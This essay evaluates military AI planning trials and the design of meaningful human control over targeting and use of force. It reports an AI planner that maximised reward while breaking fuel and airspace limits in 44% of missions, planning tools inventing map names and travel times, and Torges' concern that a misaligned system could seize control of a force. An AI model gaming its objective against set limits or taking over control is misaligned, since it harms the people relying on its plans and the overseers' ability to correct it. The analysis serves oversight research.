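DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with an early decision in battle management. When a crew spots an enemy radar or a stranded friendly unit, it has to work out which actions, from attack to rescue to resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with new software from four companies and a team of military coders, according to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

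Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that average decision time fell seven-fold with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error." Cannon credited the shorter decision time to people and software together but the other gains to the software, so it is unclear how many of the solutions the crews had reviewed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the aids doubled the number of problems people could address.

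On that reading, the software augmented the crews, at least in output. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the crews did the aided run second. More output at the same error rate also means more errors to find. A crew that used to produce 20 solutions, two of them wrong, would now produce 60, six of them wrong.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested tools for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without machine help and then built tools for them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems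 in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But not all ten would work, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave an example in which the software had chosen a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

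Both accounts can be true if many of the human plans were also unworkable. The Department of War gives a validity figure for only one tool. It says the tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time and that a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90%.

The eight seconds do not include the time an officer needs to find the infrared weapon under the cloud. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. Checking an hour's output at ten seconds per solution would take one officer almost 17 hours, and ten seconds is not long to catch a subtle error. A commander can use only a handful of options, so the software would be more useful if it picked the right five instead of listing 300.

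The organisers compared human-only crews with crews that had the tools, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork. But the published figures mostly describe the software's output, and they don't show whether the crews chose better weapons.

### 97% against 48%

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result of the series. American, Canadian and British operators had to generate full courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

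*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the project, qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

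- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Most participants knew air operations, but they had one hour for problems that also involved space, cyber or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The organisers put people under stress on purpose, which did not affect the software.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.
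- Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework, and none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Some of these conditions resemble war, where staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The data preparation is less realistic, because in a real operation new information arrives in whatever form the sender used, and nobody has time to clean it first.

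The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better by luck. Luck would hardly matter with thousands of plans per tool, but Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges scored.

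DASH 3 also did not fully test the kind of mistake that Claude reported from DASH 2. The simulation could not properly include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without hallucinations can still use a weapon unsuited to the weather, such as an infrared weapon in cloud.

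### What could a reviewer add?

DASH 3 scored the people and the software separately, so it can't show how well they would do together. The inequality for synergy gives a rough idea of how good reviewers would have to be. Suppose officers could repair the best tool's bad plans at the same 48% rate at which people produced good ones. In 100 plans they would repair about 1.4 of the 3 bad ones:

0.03 × 0.48 = 0.0144

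The officers could then spoil at most 1.4 of the 97 good plans, or about 1 in 67, without making the software's output worse overall. With the DASH 2 tool that was right 70% of the time, the same officers could spoil about 1 in 5.

This assumes that repairing a plan is as hard as making one. Repair may be easier, since an officer who knows infrared sensors needs only a glance at the weather report, or harder, since a good tool's bad plans are likely to be the ones whose faults are least visible.

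Reviewing is easier when the software supplies spare plans, because an officer who discards plans instead of altering them can reject some good ones and still have enough left. Suppose 3 of 100 plans are bad, and the officer rejects half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones. On average, 88.8 plans remain, of which 87.3 are good, so the share of good plans rises from 97% to 98.3%. Screening raises that share whenever the officer rejects bad plans at a higher rate than good ones, which is a much easier standard to meet than 1 in 67. It doesn't help when every plan has the same fault, such as a wrong position for an enemy radar.

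First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and described using them as a starting point. The Air Force has not published a score for the finished plans, which would have been the most useful number in the series.

### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three steps in a trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One tool recommended actions to take against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third built a plan around each match by adding supporting units. Six companies and the military coding team built the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation linked tools from different companies through software that the Air Force Research Laboratory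 wrote to pass data between them.

Members of the Space Force took part as users for the first time. They and the Air Force battle managers also evaluated the tools and told the developers sitting behind them what was wrong. Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, but completed five or six in about that time with the tool.

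Sochia's team had also practised for a week, and the developers had been adapting the tools to the users. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the trial, said that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week. Some of that rise could have come from better software and some from users learning what to ask for. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that the first trends resembled the earlier gains in speed.

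Errors can build up when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are unrelated and none catches another's mistakes, all three will be right in 91% of cases. Across all 13 steps, that falls to 67%. An officer who checks only the final plan has to find errors from any of the earlier steps, such as a misidentified ship carried through every later step.

Another DASH followed in the summer of 2026, and Edwards (2026) reported on it that September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs and runs with companies' tools, and says software measured both in real time. The scenarios included logistics problems and rules of engagement that changed partway through. Frost said that a well-designed team can free up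 an operator's attention, but the official account contains no performance figures.

Ohlund wants future trials to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would more closely resemble a commander's decisions. These problems would be harder to score, because judges can agree more easily on whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a route than on whether a risk was worth taking.

The five trials made different comparisons:

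| Trial | Aided crews against unaided crews | Software against people | Aided crews against software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decision time, and probably the number of problems and valid solutions | Errors | None published |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Part of the design, but without separate figures | Speed, number of options, accuracy | None published |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | None published | Speed, share of valid plans | None published |
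| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's estimate | None published | None published |
| DASH, summer 2026 | Part of the design, but without figures | None published | None published |

None of the trials tested synergy, because that requires scores for the software alone (the last column) and for people alone. Getting the software's score would take little extra work. The software could save its first-choice plan before any officer sees it, and judges could score that plan, the crew's final plan and an unaided crew's plan for the same problem without knowing which was which.

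### Two sets of plans for one commander

The German Air Force came close to this design in 2022. *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* (Meeuwissen, 2025) describes a study that began within NATO in 2017 to find the most laborious task in an air headquarters. That task was planning composite air operations, in which different kinds of aircraft fly one mission together. Few officers can plan them, and they have little time and a lot of data.

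A planning agent learned to plan from thousands of scenarios. At the exercise Kalkar Sky in February 2022, it received the same data as the human planners. The commander could then choose the best of several plans from the agent and several from the human planners. Within its limits, the agent could produce an air plan in 30 seconds, and people could then add timings and other details.

The agent attacked only known targets, and the test left out night operations, weather, air-to-air refuelling and defensive fighters. Meeuwissen judges the agent successful but calls the test very small, and does not report how often the commander preferred the agent's plans. If umpires had scored every plan and recorded which one the commander picked, the exercise would have tested whether a person choosing between human and machine plans gets better results than following either source alone.

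Meeuwissen also explains why faster planning may not speed up operations equally. A NATO air headquarters takes 72 hours to turn planning into a daily order for its units. Software could shorten much of this process. But part of the time lets the headquarters plan several days ahead for munitions and aircraft, and gives units notice for preparations, such as loading bombs, that a 30-second plan would not speed up.

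### "The machine said it was okay"

The US Army War College has published the most critical accounts of generative AI in planning. In late May 2025 its war-gamers used Scale AI's Donovan system in a week-long classified game. Wilcox and Pfaff report that Donovan guessed movement times from its data instead of calculating them. It could not reason about geography, and it did not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements, so the faults remained.

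*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in which a team of officers relied on Donovan, an AI planning aid. The officers were on a course for Army theatre staffs, and they played the game, set in the Pacific, on 18 July 2025. The organisers had discouraged them from using Donovan at the start, but they asked it for a solution as soon as they had permission. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan could not work. One of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

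The team anchored on the first draft, as one would expect of a staff in a hurry, even though the organisers had tried to make them think first. They did find the error, which suggests that checking a plan against available resources before anyone develops it would have prevented most of the damage. No second team played the same game unaided, so it is unknown whether the officers would have thought of a better plan themselves.

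The other game is weaker evidence. Army strategists in training had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither their proposals nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations, because it can only extend patterns in its training data. One omission can't establish that, especially as the students missed the same point and the scenario didn't mention Taiwan. The students' final proposal was also much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply followed it on how aggressively to respond.

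Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential." Donovan was running GPT-4o, and a newer system can use a dedicated program to calculate travel times. But a stronger model would not have prevented the anchoring, because a better plan would have been even more persuasive.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a small number of students had access to a language model. The students used it most in mission analysis and less as planning went on. Often they asked one another instead. Many were keen at first but gave up when they could not get anything useful from the model.

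Students also turned to the model mostly for subjects they didn't know. An artillery officer was eager to use it when assigned to plan logistics or information operations. In the largest exercise, where more students worked in their own specialties, they saw little need for it and found its answers redundant. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people rely on the model most where they are least able to correct it. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which every team must compare its analysis with the model's. Experts would then have to check the model's answers too, and a logistics officer who finds 95% of an answer redundant may be the only person able to see that the other 5% is wrong. Chapa and Cantu measured usage and students' opinions, so their results don't show whether the model improved the plans.

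A brigade staff in the 101st Airborne used AI to produce three complete orders in about 23 hours each, according to its account published by the Modern War Institute. The section chiefs caught wrong travel times and invented names for lines and boundaries on the map. The staff considers the pace much faster than usual, but it had no brigade working without AI to compare itself with.

The Army Research Laboratory is testing a more ambitious tool, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. Leaders can show it what they want by drawing on a shared map, which may help with the geographical problems that Donovan had. The Army took it to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) states the aim of cutting planning time from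 days or hours to seconds but reports no results.

### Controlled studies in 2026

*Media Monitor* (2026), an item on the news site Newsroom America, reports the most promising result of 2026. A leading defence research organisation reportedly found that planning teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. This would be direct evidence of augmentation, but it is one of the hardest results to check because the item doesn't name the organisation. The item also promotes an e-book by Scale AI, the maker of Donovan.

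A sponsored page for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* applies the 36% figure to planning time as a whole, but the figure is for mission analysis, one of seven planning steps. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the planning time, finishing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by 9%. The figure is also weak evidence without details of how many teams took part, what task they did and how judges rated quality.

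The staff college comparison by Weist and Kepley also found a large time saving, but it had only one group on each side. Kahn and colleagues had a larger sample, but their cadets were identifying aircraft rather than planning.

A controlled study without human participants is relevant to interpreting scores such as the 97% in DASH 3. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained seven AI planners, each on 8,000 practice missions, to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. Crewed aircraft had to return with fuel in reserve and stay out of closed airspace. The planner that simply maximised its reward scored highest but broke at least one of these limits in 44% of its test missions.

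Other planners only had to keep their violations below a set average, which can hide a dangerously high rate in some situations. Bagci and colleagues give the example of a cautious plan that never breaks a limit in one kind of situation but does so 10% of the time in another. If the two are equally common, the average is 5%, so a tool that allows a 5% average will recommend the plan in both. In their experiment, a planner could meet its required average and still break limits at almost four times the allowed rate in one scenario. Their own planner allows only plans that a separate risk model predicts to be safe enough, and it was the only one whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario.

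The DASH 3 figure is an average of this kind. If a tenth of the problems involved ships and all the invalid plans were for those problems, a tool that was 97% valid overall would fail on 30% of the ship problems. A staff planning to protect a drifting ship would need to know the failure rate for ship problems.

Bagci and colleagues also calculate that testers need at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time. Testing five kinds of mission would take 295 flawless trials, which a simulator can run but a two-week exercise with human crews probably can't. A planner that always recommends standing down would also have a perfect safety record, so testers have to track how often a tool recommends standing down when a good plan was available.

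The system a headquarters uses may differ from the one that was tested, even if the test was thorough. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Most assume that a system has known inputs and fixed connections and stays the same after testing. But AI agents choose their own sources and tools, keep a memory that grows with use, and hand tasks to other agents. Linked tools like those in the May 2026 trial are also hard to test because the Air Force wants to be able to swap one company's product for another's. With four interchangeable tools for each of three steps, there are 64 combinations, and testing one gives only limited evidence about the others.

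Richard and colleagues therefore recommend making narrower claims, such as that a tool works for a specified kind of mission, and attaching an expiry condition to every test result. A staff might have to retest its planning tool whenever the supplier changes the model. Unfavourable results would expire too, so the War College's findings about Donovan would have expired when a newer model replaced GPT-4o.

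## What does human responsibility require of the design?

An army may have to keep officers involved in choosing targets even when a planning tool performs better without them, because somebody has to be legally responsible for each attack and a program can't be. For example, a tool might choose suitable targets 97 times in 100 when it works alone and 95 times when officers review its choices.

### Who answers for an attack

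The law of armed conflict puts its duties on people. Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack," so it covers staff officers as well as their commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also decide against an attack if they expect its harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the principles behind both duties. Commanders can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and did nothing to prevent.

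These rules depend on what people could have known and how carefully they checked. A commander who relied on a thorough but mistaken intelligence report may have acted lawfully, while one who shelled a village without checking may have broken the law even if the village turned out to be full of enemy soldiers. An accuracy score measures only how the choices turned out, so it can't show whether anyone made the judgement the law requires.

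Some of these judgements cannot be checked against a correct answer. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recounts a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. Software could estimate how many people are in the building, but the legal principles do not determine which option to choose.

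If human review really does add two wrong targets in every hundred, it may also cause deaths that would otherwise have been avoided. The added risk of error is easier to justify for a decision that weighs civilian lives against a military gain than for a convoy timetable. It is very hard to justify if the reviewer only signs, because the army then accepts more errors without anyone having judged the attack.

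*Meaningful human control* is the usual term for human involvement that goes beyond formal approval. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which more than 3,000 AI experts signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons beyond such control. Van Diggelen and colleagues extend the idea to decision support, because software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile can lead someone later in the process to open fire. The experiments on automation support using AI to gather and organise information, but mistakes at that stage can still result in deaths.

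### Sixty plans an hour

A paper by Boardman and Butcher, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for a 2019 NATO workshop broke human control down into six conditions. We can test them on a hypothetical case in which software proposes 60 actions an hour around the bridge, from supply runs to air strikes, and one officer approves them all.

| Condition | How it could fail | What might help |
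|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | A rejection needs a written reason, while an approval takes one click | Equal effort for both, and a commander who backs refusals |
| Power to affect the system | The officer can block a strike but can't delay it or move the aim point | Plans that people can edit and recall |
| Time | The officer has one minute per plan | A limit on how many plans reach each officer |
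| Understanding of the situation | The screen shows a tank but not the family that moved in next door overnight | Recent patrol reports, with their age |
| Understanding of the system | The officer doesn't know that the tool ignores cloud | Training on the tool's known errors |
| Ability to predict the system | Approving one strike makes the tool reassign guns that were covering the infantry | A preview of what else will change |

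Time is the easiest condition to check. If a proper review takes four minutes, one officer can review 15 plans an hour, so the headquarters needs four officers or must act on fewer plans.

Freedom of choice is harder to observe, but the log of decisions provides some evidence. If 3% of the plans are bad and the officer catches half of them, the officer would reject at least 1.5 plans per 100 on average. The chance of no rejections in 500 plans would be about 1 in 1,900. An officer who has approved 500 in a row therefore probably has a better tool than it appeared in tests, or isn't really checking. A commander could find out which by slipping a few bad plans into an exercise.

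The conditions also affect one another. Better information on the screen doesn't help an officer who has no time to read it. The designer can't supply all six, because the commander decides how fast the staff must work and what happens to someone who says no.

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people moral decisions they can't really make. In their example, a self-driving car suddenly hands a difficult situation back to its driver, who then becomes a scapegoat for a flaw in the design. This is known as a *moral crumple zone* because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The officer with 60 plans an hour is in much the same position.

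The six conditions do not specify how much understanding is enough. If officers had to trace every calculation in a neural network, no army could use one. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) set a more practical standard in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*: people should know how the system behaves. Drivers can use satellite navigation responsibly without knowing its algorithm, as long as they know it follows roads and obeys basic traffic rules.

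### Control before the approval

If human control consists of a single approval at the end, one person has to correct everything that went wrong earlier. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues argue that control should instead be spread across the stages leading to an attack, because people make moral decisions at many of them. They cite an analysis that divides this process into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war, so some control would be exercised long before the operation.

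At the bridge, it might look like this:

- **Choosing data.** Months earlier, developers and officers select the images from which the software learns to recognise vehicles. If they include too few civilian trucks, it may label a bread van as an army lorry, and an officer who sees only the label at three in the morning can't repair that.
- **Setting rules.** The evening before, the commander and a legal adviser forbid the tool to propose strikes within 300 metres of the church where refugees are sheltering.
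- **Approving.** During the attack, officers judge individual plans against the latest reports.
- **Monitoring.** Someone watches what happens, can stop an action, and compares the result with what the tool predicted.

People who make moral decisions early have more time to think but know less about the situation than people who make them late. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want people to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and still be able to adjust them at the last minute.

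Rules can also direct the officer's attention to the plans that need it. If 12 of the 60 plans are strikes and each gets four minutes, the officer spends 48 minutes on them and has 15 seconds for each of the other 48 plans. That is too little time for a real review, so the rule that let those plans through has in effect approved them, and whoever wrote the rule should answer for it. Relying on a rule in this way may be acceptable for supply runs. It is much harder to defend for strikes, because a target may have moved since the rule was written the evening before.

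Such rules need to expire. The 2025 paper describes the Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a specified signature and then attacks it without human approval. Its makers limited the flight time so that the person who launches it has to foresee only the next two hours. They did not design it for cities, where too much can change in that time. A rule for a planning tool could also expire after a set time, or as soon as a patrol reports that the refugees have left the church.

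The same paper distinguishes five patterns of control, each with different demands on people. Someone who steers a machine in real time needs situation awareness, and a group that shares the steering needs to pool it. Someone who prescribes actions in advance has to anticipate the situations the machine will meet. Someone who gives it only a goal must also understand how it turns goals into actions. In the fifth pattern, people and machines work as a team, and people need well-founded trust in the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues thought this pattern was not yet feasible, partly because language models were still poor at teamwork. Models have improved since then, but an army would still have to establish that its trust in them was justified.

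They advise against the more complex patterns unless there is a compelling reason, such as jammed communications or an attack too fast for a person to follow. One drawback is that the more people share control, the harder it is to name who should answer for a mistake. A person who set only a general goal can also more easily deny having intended the result. Spreading control works only if the staff records who chose the data, wrote each rule and approved each exception. Otherwise the developers and the approving officer can blame each other.

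Soldiers seem to prefer control that doesn't interrupt them. For the 2023 chapter, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with a dog-shaped robot, searching for victims of an explosion. Several said that human control was important but should not require approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Eight people's impressions of a simulation are weak evidence, but they suggest a design with rules set beforehand and a clear view of what the machine is doing.

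A machine can also detect a morally sensitive situation and leave the decision to a person, as in one of the chapter's patterns. For example, a surveillance drone could report that civilians have appeared below, and an operator would choose between flying low to search thoroughly and climbing to protect the civilians' privacy. This takes less of the operator's attention, but no one will make that choice if the drone fails to detect the civilians.

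### What is known from current wars

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), published by the University of Southern Denmark, is a broad review of AI in military decisions on the use of force. It covers the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that armed forces are increasingly building AI into these decisions. They present people as the final decision-makers, but in some situations people may not be involved enough, or think critically enough, when they select targets.

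That is a conclusion about risk. The review draws on academic work, policy papers, press reports and conference discussions. Nadibaidze and colleagues often could not tell which technology a system contained and, without privileged access, struggled to identify its role in a particular attack. They present their cases as signs of a trend. There is good public evidence that armies develop and use such tools, but much less about how far any officer relied on one.

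The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, one of the Israeli systems the review covers. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine every target independently. If the report is true, those officers lacked the time that Boardman and Butcher's conditions require. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the officers saw, how long they looked and how often they refused to authorise a strike.

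Nadibaidze and colleagues also object to the word "support," because it implies that a tool strengthens the person's role, although some tools appear to weaken it. They recommend practical guidance and training in how to question a machine's output, as well as international standards or binding law. They finished their research in September 2024, before the trials of language models in staff work.

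Speed remains a concern. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Can it be wrong to refuse AI?

Meerveld and colleagues think rejecting AI is itself irresponsible. A staff that declines a tool still makes decisions, and it relies on tired people who anchor on the first report they read. If software would have identified a building as a school before it was struck, the staff that chose to work without that software bears some responsibility for the strike.

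Van Diggelen and colleagues make a similar argument about bans. An army that rejects a robot because people can't control it in every possible situation may have to send soldiers into the line of fire in its place. They would instead restrict where a system may operate. Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire by itself at incoming missiles, does so only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. They accept that no setting is safe enough for some systems, which would then in effect be banned.

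Sceptics fear that human judgement will become a formality, both because of automation bias and because fewer people will be involved. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armies are protected from catastrophic orders partly because many officers and soldiers have to carry them out, and can refuse in narrow circumstances. As autonomous systems replace these people, a single hacker, coup plotter or misaligned system could gain control of much of the force. A headquarters that cuts its planners from eight to three has the same problem on a smaller scale, because five fewer people can object to an unlawful plan.

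Torges looks to the control of nuclear weapons for remedies. Armies can authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one post controls, and check the orders themselves, for instance by requiring two people to agree or by allowing refusals on legal grounds. Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist checks on the orders themselves, which constrain them, and these checks usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

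Both sides want people to make the final decision. They disagree about whether people will still exercise real judgement after months of working with a good tool. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a model's suggestions led people to catch fewer of its errors, which gives the sceptics some support. That result is a reason to be careful about tools that propose an answer. But a program that compares a finished target list with a register of schools and hospitals adds a check without replacing anyone. Refusing it would be hard to defend, though staff would still have to look for schools and hospitals missing from the register.

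### What governments have agreed

A report from NATO's research organisation identifies 17 possible methods for putting human control into practice, according to a summary by the news site Nordic Defence Sector. The methods range from design guidelines and measures of situation awareness to training for whole organisations. The researchers found broad agreement that human control is necessary but much less about what it involves, and they recommend no universal solution. Their "bow-tie" model, the subject of a chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), connects control by individuals with the system, the organisation and society. The report offers research advice and does not bind NATO's members.

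The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not specify which levels are appropriate, and the quoted requirement does not mean a person must approve each strike. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not seem to apply to a planning aid that only drafts courses of action for a staff.

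States have made little progress on international rules. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to negotiate a binding agreement on human control over the use of force. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join the declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, although the Chinese delegation promoted what it calls "human-centered" military AI. Israel and Russia did not sign either, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

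Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two largest military powers, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails." China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*, though Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control." Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to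 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In an earlier, narrower and clearer promise, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That promise covers one rare decision at the top of government, whereas a headquarters makes hundreds of decisions a day with AI's help.

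Bessent described the new agreement in two ways. In one version, people must be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, which would include a brigade's choice of convoy routes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a person. A president who orders the operation satisfies that version, even if nobody reads the target list afterwards.
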